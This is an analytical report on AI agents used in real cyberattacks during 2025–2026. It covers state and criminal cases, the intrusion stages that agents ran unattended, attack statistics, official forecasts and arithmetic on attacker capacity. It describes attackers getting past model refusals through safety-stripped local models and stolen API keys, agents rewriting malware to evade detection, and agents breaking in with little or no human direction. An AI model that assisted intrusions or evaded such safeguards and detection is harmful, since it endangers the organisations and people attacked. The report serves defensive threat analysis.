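The evidence on state-backed groups is thinner than on criminals. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google's September findings included a China-linked espionage group, with a history of attacking governments, that had built an AI-assisted pipeline for breaking into systems and for its work afterward. The models helped it write attack scripts and deceptive emails. SiliconANGLE describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Google's Gemini to design a framework to automate the early steps of an intrusion. The group got only as far as trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. An Iranian group used AI mainly for reconnaissance, translation and deceptive messages, and had less clear results when it tried to reverse-engineer software. All of these groups automated noticeably less than GTG-1002, or at least Google could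 see less of what they did.

The Israeli firm Dream reported that a suspected Chinese group used eight coordinated agents to break into a government network in Taiwan, take over accounts and steal data over about four days, with minimal human oversight. If the report is right, this would be the most autonomous state campaign after GTG-1002. Security Arsenal, which summarises the case, dates it to early July 2025, two months before the campaign that Anthropic called the first reported of its kind. Either the case is an overlooked precedent or the date is a misprint for 2026. Security Arsenal's stage-by-stage account adds little evidence, because it infers what the agents "almost certainly" did from how such systems usually work. The case shouldn't carry much weight until a fuller account confirms it.

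Two other reports describe attacks on governments. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) analyses an operation against government servers that combined custom malware, webshells and the theft of logins. In August, Cisco's research group Talos reported on UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group that uses agents to attack government, media, technology and gaming organisations. ReversingLabs describes the group as financially motivated cybercriminals, so an attack on a government is not a reliable sign that a state is behind it.

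### Which stages ran unattended

The table sorts the five best-documented cases by stage. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't establish whether the agents did the work.

| Case | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft (Google, September) | Agents | Attacker got in before the agents started | Unclear | Unclear | Agents collected the credentials |
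| Ransomware (Unit 42, September) | Agents | Attacker broke in, agents gained wider access | Agents | Agents, with one attempt blocked | Agents took cloud keys |
| DeepSeek session (Unit 42, July) | Agent | Agent tried and failed | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| CyberStrikeAI (TrendAI, October) | Agents | Agents tested weaknesses | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| exploit_agent (Google, November) | Agents looked for flaws in updates | Agents | Unclear | Unclear | Data stolen, unclear by whom |

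Agents did reconnaissance in every case. exploit_agent is the only case of unattended exploitation that appears to have worked, and the ransomware attack is the only one in which agents clearly did the later stages, with a person making the important decisions. No criminal case combines the two, so none shows a whole campaign run unattended. An attacker could presumably combine them, since nothing about the agents in the ransomware attack suggests that they needed a person to give them the foothold. The strongest models on AISI's ranges have already done most of the sequence on a simulated network.

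*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 study published on 24 November, examines several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across more than one kind of platform. Its topics include reconnaissance, the theft of logins, gaining wider permissions and lateral movement. As in the individual cases, the agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

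### Old weaknesses, tried faster

The agents in these cases mostly got in, or tried to, through weaknesses that security teams already knew about, although AI has let attackers try more of them. TrendAI's researchers wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". exploit_agent and DeepSeek both attacked flaws with published fixes. The ransomware agents relied on passwords that employees had left in code, and Unit 42 stresses that the attacker needed neither a zero-day nor exceptional skill.

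Google Threat Intelligence Group reported one exception in May, a criminal with a zero-day exploit that the group believed AI had helped to develop. The criminal planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. AI contributed to one part of exploitation, and a person was planning the rest.

Attackers can also exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. When PaperCut disclosed two flaws in its print management software in late August, attackers were already using them. Within a day, security researchers had used language models to produce working attacks. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the security firm GreyNoise believes that its operators also built their attacks with AI. In one network, the intruders went from a foothold to full administrator control within minutes,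 Riley reports.

Conventional scripts can also take over a badly configured network in minutes, so a takeover that fast isn't by itself evidence of an agent. The time attackers need to turn a fix into an attack matters more. An organisation that installs updates once a month was reasonably safe when this took several weeks, but it isn't safe if it takes a day or two. Google's count of zero-days also rose sharply in August.

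Many of the fast attacks don't work, however. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Google judged that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them, according to Otto. Unreliable output also slowed GTG-1002, whose operators had to check everything Claude told them. An agent that tests its own attacks by launching them, as exploit_agent does, doesn't need a person to check them, but it runs these tests on a real victim's server, where each failure may leave a trace.

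Several attackers sought AI services or computing power. The ransomware attacker used stolen keys to run further work on the victim's AI services at the victim's expense. The operator in TrendAI's second case was looking for cheap computing for AI models, and someone who found an exposed login in April used it to rent expensive processors on a victim's account. The costs AISI measured on Zero Energy may therefore overstate what some criminals pay.

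### Noise in real attacks

Agents made a lot of noise on the ranges because nothing discouraged it, and the cases show that real attackers' agents are noisy too. According to Riley, Google says that unrestricted agents leave so many traces that their attacks are, for now, easier to detect. Unit 42 also says that agents leave recognisable signs. After the ransomware attack, it advised defenders to watch for sudden bursts of requests and for the files that agents write for one another.

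When its operator asked for a file server, the DeepSeek agent started one in a folder that contained the whole operation, including attack code, lists of targets and access keys, and opened it to the internet. Unit 42 learned almost everything it knows about the case from this mistake. An experienced person would probably have used a separate folder, but the agent did only what was asked. The operator had been careful to empty folders after use elsewhere, but apparently didn't check this one.

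The alerts and traces an intruder leaves help defenders only if someone acts on them in time. Investigators found most of the traces in these reports afterwards. The ransomware attack lasted ten hours and the credential theft less than six, so an intrusion that starts at midnight can be over before the security team arrives for work, however many alerts it sets off. Most of the AI defenders in the larger *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* exercises noticed the attacker early enough that they would have had time to stop attacks as short as these. Automatic controls can stop an intruder even if no one notices the intrusion, and the only firm block in the ransomware case came from a rule that was already in place.

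Investigators find noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones, so the published cases would look noisy even if most AI attacks were quiet.

### What gets into a case report

That bias extends beyond noise, because the best-documented cases come from attackers who made mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, TrendAI found all three of its campaigns on exposed servers, and DeepSeek exposed its operator's server. These cases are the most useful because investigators could read the attackers' own files, but careful attackers don't leave such files exposed. A well-run intelligence service is unlikely to appear in this sample until somebody catches it another way.

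Attackers who run their own models are also harder to observe. Google suspects that one China-linked group has been running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had hacked, where commercial model developers can't see its requests. As open-weight models improve, those developers' records will cover a smaller share of attacks.

Investigators often have to infer that an agent was involved. A session log, as in the DeepSeek case, is direct evidence. A script's style is weaker evidence, because many programmers now write scripts with AI, and a person may be controlling a script that a chatbot wrote earlier. Speed is also weak evidence. Later accounts tend to state the inference with more certainty. Google wrote in May that it *believed* AI had helped develop the criminal's zero-day attack, and by September SiliconANGLE was calling it the "first confirmed case".

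The companies that publish these reports also sell protection against what they describe. Unit 42's account of the ransomware attack ends by recommending its own service against AI attacks. This gives the company a reason to choose dramatic cases and describe them as autonomous, though it is no reason to think the attack didn't happen. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, from July, its director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, said that demand for "AI impact" made AI attacks look more common in the media than they were, and that he had seen no meaningful shift in what attackers could do. His colleague Richard Emerson described a ransomware agent that carried out an extortion from end to end but was not fully autonomous.

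A few weeks later, in August, Unit 42 warned journalists that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, CyberScoop reported. The two statements can be reconciled because Piazza was talking about attacks Unit 42 had observed, while the August warning was largely about the demonstrated capabilities of the newest models. The ransomware case and exploit_agent, both published since, have brought the observed attacks closer to what Unit 42 warned about. They are still a handful of incidents among the hundreds that Unit 42 alone investigates in a year, and case reports can't show what share of the rest involved an agent.

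## Attack counts and official assessments

If AI agents are doing much of the work of intrusions, attack counts should rise, because an attacker who spends less time on each target can attack more of them. Several counts did rise in the second half of 2026, but it is much harder to tell how much of the rise AI caused.

### Counts that rose

Google counts zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. It found an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August 2026, Otto reports. If the underlying rate had stayed at 11 and the flaws were independent, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 450 months. Zero-days are not independent, since one attacker may use several in a single campaign, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation. The figures are provisional. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its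 numbers can change as investigators discover past incidents, and that it may not know of every case.

Google's zero-day count also leaves out most of what agents did in the published cases. It includes a flaw only if attackers used it before a fix was public. Because exploit_agent works from published fixes, it could break into many websites without adding to the total. The rise in zero-days is therefore some evidence that attackers are finding new flaws faster, perhaps with AI, but weak evidence about how many organisations they broke into.

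Japan's figures are closer to a count of victims. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October would have ended with about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. Nippon.com reports a belief that many of the breaches involved AI. This is consistent with the ARTEX intrusions and the campaigns TrendAI found against Japanese targets, but the belief is not based on a count.

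Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving ready-made attack frameworks. The framework getting the most attention, ARTEX, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold that people or agents could use later.

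The "marked rise" is not quantified. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in an earlier period, between January and May, or about 40 a month, Computer Weekly reports. That total can't serve as a baseline for the rise because it doesn't separate AI-assisted attacks from the rest.

### No comparable rise in September

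In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI and cyber attacks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient and expected a transformation within months. On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws vendors were uncovering, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

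Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise began in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published eight days after Martin's September article, had also found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

These statements can all be true. Martin was comparing attacks with the discovery of flaws, which had grown enormously. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October alone, and attacks could rise a good deal without matching that growth. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays level, if attackers use agents for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand.

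Delayed detection probably explains some of the difference too. Organisations often learn of an intrusion weeks or months later, if at all, so an autumn rise would appear gradually in the numbers. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the annual review covers the year to 31 August, so its period ended just before the rise began.

### Why the counts are hard to read

If attackers switched to tools that are easier to detect, counts of detected attacks would rise even if the number of attacks didn't. The NCSC says that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may not be. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers launch 1,000 attacks a month, and defenders detect 10% of those run by people and 40% of those run by agents. If the attackers switch half of their attacks from people to agents, the number detected rises from 100 to 250.

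Breach reports are also an imperfect measure of attacks. A company files a report only after it discovers the breach and decides that the law requires one, which may be long after the intruder got in. One break-in at a supplier that holds data for 50 firms can produce 50 reports. News coverage of AI attacks may also lead a company to search its records and find an intrusion from the summer. These effects could have inflated Japan's October figure, though they are unlikely to explain all of the eightfold rise.

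Defenders' use of AI both lowers and raises the counts. The British government tested AI on its networks in Project DROMOS, which grew from a four-week pilot and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. If defenders repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, it never becomes a zero-day. But AI that sorts through alerts, like the system that caught the intruders at Hugging Face, also finds break-ins that staff would have missed, which raises the count of incidents. Each published fix also gives a system like exploit_agent another clue about how to exploit the flaw.

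The hardest problem is deciding which attacks AI agents ran. The NCSC says the tools the agents use offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, so an agent and a person may leave similar traces. Sometimes it isn't clear at first whether there was an attack. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that after widespread outages in the United States in November, officials blamed most of the disruption on technical faults.

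Based on these counts, attacks very probably increased in the autumn of 2026, and AI very probably contributed. But nobody has published a figure for the share of attacks that agents ran, or the share they ran unattended.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC also makes forecasts, using a probability yardstick shared by British government analysts in which "highly likely" means 80–90%, "likely" 55–75% and "unlikely" 25–35%.

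The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists three areas where the agency expects gains in efficiency and scale: ransomware, the exploitation of flaws, and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). Among the five stages, the expected change is therefore clearest in exploitation.

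The NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, Martin reports. It thinks it likely that by then they will be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by Horne at the London defence think tank. The more alarming event can reasonably have the higher probability because a single attack would make that forecast true, while the other requires many.

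The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers China probably the best equipped.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these numbers because it draws on classified intelligence. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses the threat to 2028, combines that intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The classified material may make the forecasts better than any an outsider could produce. The agency also has something at stake, since it launched its annual review alongside a £70 million centre for finding flaws in national infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of defensive agents.

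In 2025 the NCSC judged that, by 2027, AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. The events of autumn 2026 fit that judgment well. The NCSC also expected attackers to keep experimenting with automating parts of an intrusion, such as finding and exploiting flaws. But it thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and expected that skilled people would still be needed.

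The NCSC's forecast has held up so far for deliberate attacks, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went through all five stages with no person directing them. Agents therefore seem to have gained this ability sooner than the NCSC thought likely, even if attackers had not yet used it in deliberate attacks. Events with a 25–35% probability happen fairly often, so this is only mild evidence against the forecast.

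### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an agent a clear signal to learn from, and defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender acts on live systems that the organisation depends on, and a bad firewall rule can stop the business just as an intruder could. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

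The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that cut off every server to keep an attacker out support this argument.

The annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's post, said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the network and can monitor and change it. Chismon was writing about the present, when he thought automated defence was not ready to be relied on. The review's claim was about the future, and it made the advantage conditional on investment and disciplined adoption. On either view, the next year or two look better for attackers than for organisations that haven't taken basic security measures.

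### The response to Zero Energy

AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December, four weeks after the annual review, so the review's forecasts could not account for it. The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argued that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

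Unlike the forecasts to 2028, this warning rests on a test whose method and results AISI has published. The advice goes somewhat beyond the test, which gave little evidence about breaking in from the internet, but it still makes sense because the skills the models showed are of no use to an attacker who can't get a foothold. The advice to fix flaws within hours also fits the PaperCut case, in which researchers had working attacks within a day.

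### The FBI warning of 5 December

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. Skinner explains that the FBI uses the term because of an executive order from the Trump administration.

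Constantin (2026) writes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the tools automate every step, from the first scan to data theft. The FBI was more cautious, writing that attackers use ARTEX and similar frameworks to "streamline multiple phases" of an intrusion, from reconnaissance through exfiltration, which they can do while still directing each phase. Most of the activity the notice describes in detail is searching for exposed systems and testing logins, so the evidence is strongest for reconnaissance and the beginning of exploitation, as it was for CyberStrikeAI.

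The FBI based the notice on reports it had received and its own investigations. It did not name victims or attackers, announce any arrests or say how many campaigns it knew of. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, Skinner reports. The FBI did publish 102 internet addresses linked to the activity, which other organisations can use to look for the same intruders. Critics had faulted Anthropic for withholding that kind of evidence in 2025. The addresses can help confirm that an attack took place, but they do not show how much of it an agent carried out.

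The FBI also wants organisations to automate the first response, so that software revokes stolen logins and isolates affected machines at once and staff review the decision afterwards. This conflicts less than it seems with Chismon's view that a person should weigh each action, because the NCSC tells defenders to judge automation partly by how far an action reaches and how easily they can reverse it. Pellworth Medical could safely let software suspend one employee's login at midnight, since a mistake would at worst annoy the employee, but letting it shut down the ordering system is a much harder choice.

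## How much more a small team can do, and where people hold it back

The NCSC expects AI to let attackers work on a larger scale. How much larger depends mostly on the work that agents leave to people, because attackers' own time is still limited.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose an intrusion used to take one skilled person 100 hours. Agents now do a share f of that work, s times as fast as the person did. The person still spends (1 − f) of the old time on the rest, and the agents need f/s of it for their part. The number of intrusions the person can attempt in a given time therefore rises by this factor:

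capacity gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

The formula is Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. If f, the share of the work that agents do, is 90% and the agents are ten times as fast as a person, 100 hours of work becomes 10 hours of human work and 9 hours of agent work, which is about 5.3 times as fast.

| Share of work the agents do | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Ceiling (instant agents) |
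|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |

Making agents faster helps less and less, because the work left to people limits how much a small team can do. If agents do 90% of the work, the team can do at most 10 times as much, even if the agents finish instantly. Cutting the human share from 10% to 2% raises that limit to 50 times.

In the formula, f must be a share of the time that people used to spend. Anthropic has described its 80–90% figure for GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage group, in more than one way. One version is a share of the work that people previously had to do, which would imply that a team could do at most five to ten times as much as before. A share of actions or requests doesn't show how much more a team can do.

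The formula also assumes that the person waits while the agents work. An operator who sets agents on several targets at once doesn't wait, so the gain can approach its ceiling even with slow agents. But agents also create new work, such as checking their false reports. If checking takes 5% of the time the whole job used to take, the ceiling at 90% automation falls from 10 to 6.7. The formula counts attempts, not successes. An operator who makes ten times as many attempts at a third of the old success rate gets about 3.3 times as many break-ins.

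### What the decisions cost in 2025

GTG-1002's operators made at most about 120 to 180 decisions, if the four to six that Anthropic reported apply to each target separately.

The operator's workload depends more on how long each decision takes than on how many there are. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operator spent between two and 20 minutes on a review. If each of the 120 to 180 decisions took ten minutes, the total would be 20 to 30 hours, less than one person's working week. If each took an hour, which would leave time to check Claude's results properly, the total would be 120 to 180 hours, or three to four and a half working weeks.

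The difference in total time between short and long decisions grows with the number of targets. For 300 organisations, ten-minute decisions would keep one person busy for five to eight weeks, and one-hour decisions for 30 to 45 weeks. Approvals alone would hardly have slowed the group down, but careful checking could have.

### Which phases cost attackers most

The formula treats all work alike, but some phases of an attack take far more time, money or effort than others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's main danger in cyber attacks is that phases that used to be slow, expensive or difficult become fast, cheap or easy. The team, from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking how much time, money and effort a set of typical attacks takes as models improve, and compares this to how economists measure inflation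 by pricing the same basket of goods every year. It chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, after studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks.

To find the expensive phases, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the 2017 theft of data from the American credit agency Equifax. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a colleague of median skill would need without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000. They call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

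| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the attack tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as taking data or doing damage) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the attack to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing compromised machines) | 6.4% | 3 |
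| Installation (setting up lasting access) | 3.2% | 2 |

With these shares, the formula gives modest gains. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the same money would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were free as well, it would pay for 2.2 times as many. Even if every phase except actions on objectives were free, it would pay for less than six times as many.

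The average for actions on objectives depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. Without it, the phase's share falls from 17.6% to 11% and its average cost from $525,000 to $16,500. Patient spies may therefore do most of their work after getting in, unlike ordinary thieves, who do little at that point.

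Ten experts from one company made all of these estimates, which cover exceptionally damaging attacks. An attacker who breaks into small firms through weak passwords spends almost nothing on weaponization, so AI can save little there.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of the time, on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. It did best on tasks about staying hidden (40%) and worst on exploiting flaws (about 6%). GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern on Irregular's tests, where evading detection is its weak point. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, though Irregular supplied both sets, the earlier one under its former name, Pattern Labs. Still, agents now seem strongest at the technical work that used to take skilled attackers the most effort, which is the collapse in attack costs that Rodriguez and colleagues warned about.

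### Operations run by one person or a few

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped to break in and chose which data to take. It also analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more.

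Anthropic concludes that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team, but it doesn't say how many victims such a team would normally have had, or whether anyone paid. It later wrote that people directed the operation throughout, so the agent was carrying out tasks that a person set.

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. That is about 15 firewalls a day, though there were fewer victims than devices because some organisations owned several. The attacker got in through control pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check,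 not through a flaw in the firewalls.

The attacker got much less from the networks behind the firewalls. AWS found that the attacker had stolen complete sets of logins from several organisations and had gone after backup servers, which often comes shortly before ransomware. But the attacker also noted repeated failures against systems that were up to date or had no open route in, and described one confirmed victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When the easy methods failed, the attacker moved on to another organisation. The attacker, who had low to medium skill, could use the plans and tools AI supplied but couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan.

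The most detailed case is BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents that the security company Acronis described in *BOSSAI* (November 2026). Acronis attributed it to a single operator in Taiwan who aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten of them, a success rate of at most about 5% if "hundreds" means at least 200. Against Thai universities, the agents picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three.

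The twelve agents also did less work than their number suggests. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a mix of active and idle agents. The Hacker News reports that the agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into the next.

The number of people involved is also in doubt. Acronis was highly confident that it was watching one person in Hualien. A week after it published its findings, investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says that three hackers set up BOSSAI, according to 張 (2026), *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*, a Chinese-language article for the news site Newtalk. Acronis had studied the attackers' server, where a colleague who never logged in would leave little trace. The same doubt applies to every claim that one person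 ran an operation.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes an operation with a much higher success rate. In the spring, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used Claude against 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of them. The report also describes a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations.

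| Operation | People | Targets | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A state group | About 30 | Up to 4 |
| Data extortion, 2025 | One | Not reported | Possibly 17 or more |
| Firewalls, early 2026 | One or a few | Not reported | More than 600 devices |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | One | 42 | At least 14 |
| Group with student members | Several | About 50 | At least 3 |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | One or three | Hundreds | About 10 |

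None of these reports gives the hours people worked or the number of victims they would have had without AI, so we can't calculate the capacity gain for any of these attacks. The table shows that one to three people can now attack dozens or hundreds of organisations within weeks or months, but that reaching more targets doesn't bring proportionally more break-ins. The hacktivist had a fraction of BOSSAI's targets but got into more organisations, probably because the hacktivist had better models and found a new flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on.

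### Choosing targets and approving steps

According to Anthropic, the people behind the 2026 operations stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Naming a target takes an operator seconds, so it barely limits how much a team can do. People will probably keep making that choice anyway, because it depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who doesn't mind who the victim is, as in the firewall case, can leave the choice to a scanning program.

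However, agents can misjudge what their operator wants. BOSSAI's agents, which had been told not to bother the operator, passed over several potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged those targets to be out of scope. An operator who had looked at the list would probably have corrected them within a minute.

Operators seem to approve risky steps mostly out of habitual caution, since nothing in the technology requires it. GTG-1002's operators approved each move to exploitation, but several attackers in Anthropic's September report had dropped such approvals by 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal ran agents that looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them without supervision. Other operations ran against several victims at once for hours or days with very little human input. The models that took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network,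 also worked without approvals.

Some attackers will still have good reasons to have a person approve an agent's actions. An intelligence service may want a person to decide before an agent enters another government's network, because a mistake could expose the operation or cause a diplomatic crisis. A criminal who attacks 500 small firms has less to lose from any one mistake. If states do keep people in these decisions, they will automate less than their tools allow.

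### Checking what agents report

The agents in the BOSSAI case produced more output than the operator could handle, and Acronis recorded many invented results. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that didn't exist, according to The Hacker News. GTG-1002 had also received false results from Claude a year earlier.

False results take more of people's time as an operation grows. If agents report 1,000 possible weaknesses, 950 of them false, and a person needs ten minutes to test each, finding the 50 real ones takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

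Much of this work can be automated, though. The Russian-speaking criminal had agents retest every finding and keep only those that gave working access. The group with student members told its agents to provide evidence, and tested attacks on its own copies of the products. A program can tell whether a login works, so people will probably stop doing this kind of checking. BOSSAI had more trouble than most because it ran on weaker models, which Acronis notes are more likely to make things up.

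Judging whether stolen material is valuable is harder to automate, so some human checking is likely to last in espionage.

### Keeping access to models and servers

BOSSAI's operator used commercial models to build the system, but the models repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Several would not continue without proof that the work was legal. Even Chinese open-source models refused, and some of the refusals included lectures on the law. The operator then turned to models altered to remove their safety training and ran them on local machines with limited computing power. These models were less effective, so safeguards seem to have reduced what the operation achieved, though they didn't prevent it.

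Other attackers stole access instead. The hacktivist worked for a month using only keys that belonged to Anthropic's customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers can resell stolen access or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense, and their activity then looks like the owner's. A market has grown up around stolen access, and some sellers defraud their buyers. One group sold discounted access to Claude but connected buyers to a different model and stole their logins.

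The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. Anthropic also found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for malicious hacking, so the attackers it caught were using weaker models than the best available.

Attackers repeatedly need new accounts, keys and servers, and agents can do some of the work of getting them. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic's findings link to Midnight Blizzard automated renting and setting up its servers. Losing access to the strongest models limits attackers more, but only while the companies that make those models can keep attackers out and open-weight models remain less capable.

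### Staying unnoticed

The same Russian group automated a task that used to slow attackers down. Security companies detect malicious programs partly by recognising ones they have seen before, so attackers have to rewrite programs that have been detected. This group's agents watched for detections and rebuilt the affected programs until security products no longer recognised them. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, a capable attacker could do this faster than defenders can respond.

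Rebuilding a program doesn't hide what it does inside a network, and agents are still weak at hiding that activity. A defender can notice an account that suddenly opens thousands of files, even if the program behind it is new. Operators also make mistakes with their own systems. The firewall attacker and the people behind BOSSAI both left servers open with their plans and stolen data on them. Investigators found more than 90,000 files on the BOSSAI operators' systems.

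Staying hidden gets harder as the number of break-ins grows. If each break-in independently has a 2% chance of leading investigators back to the attacker, the chance of being found is 18% after ten break-ins, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. The 2% is invented, but the risk also builds up at other rates. An attacker who uses agents to reach ten times as many victims gives investigators ten times as many chances. Secrecy is the only task left to people that added capacity makes harder, so it looks like a lasting limit, though it matters less to attackers in countries that won't prosecute them.

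### Turning data into money or intelligence

The end of the BOSSAI case shows how much can depend on people outside the operation. Taiwanese prosecutors say a funeral operator worked with the hackers from April to get emergency dispatch data on cardiac arrests, according to *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. The group sold the information to funeral businesses, which sent staff to the families before competitors arrived. It also listened to ambulance crews on a radio tuned to fire service channels, so the agents weren't its only source.

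Someone still had to go to the scene and persuade a grieving family. In September this led to a violent argument, the police came, and prosecutors traced the hackers through the operator. A court ordered the operator and two hackers detained, and the third hacker was released on bail. No mistake by an agent led the prosecutors to the group. Acronis, which had only the server as evidence, had thought the attacker simply wanted to compromise as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

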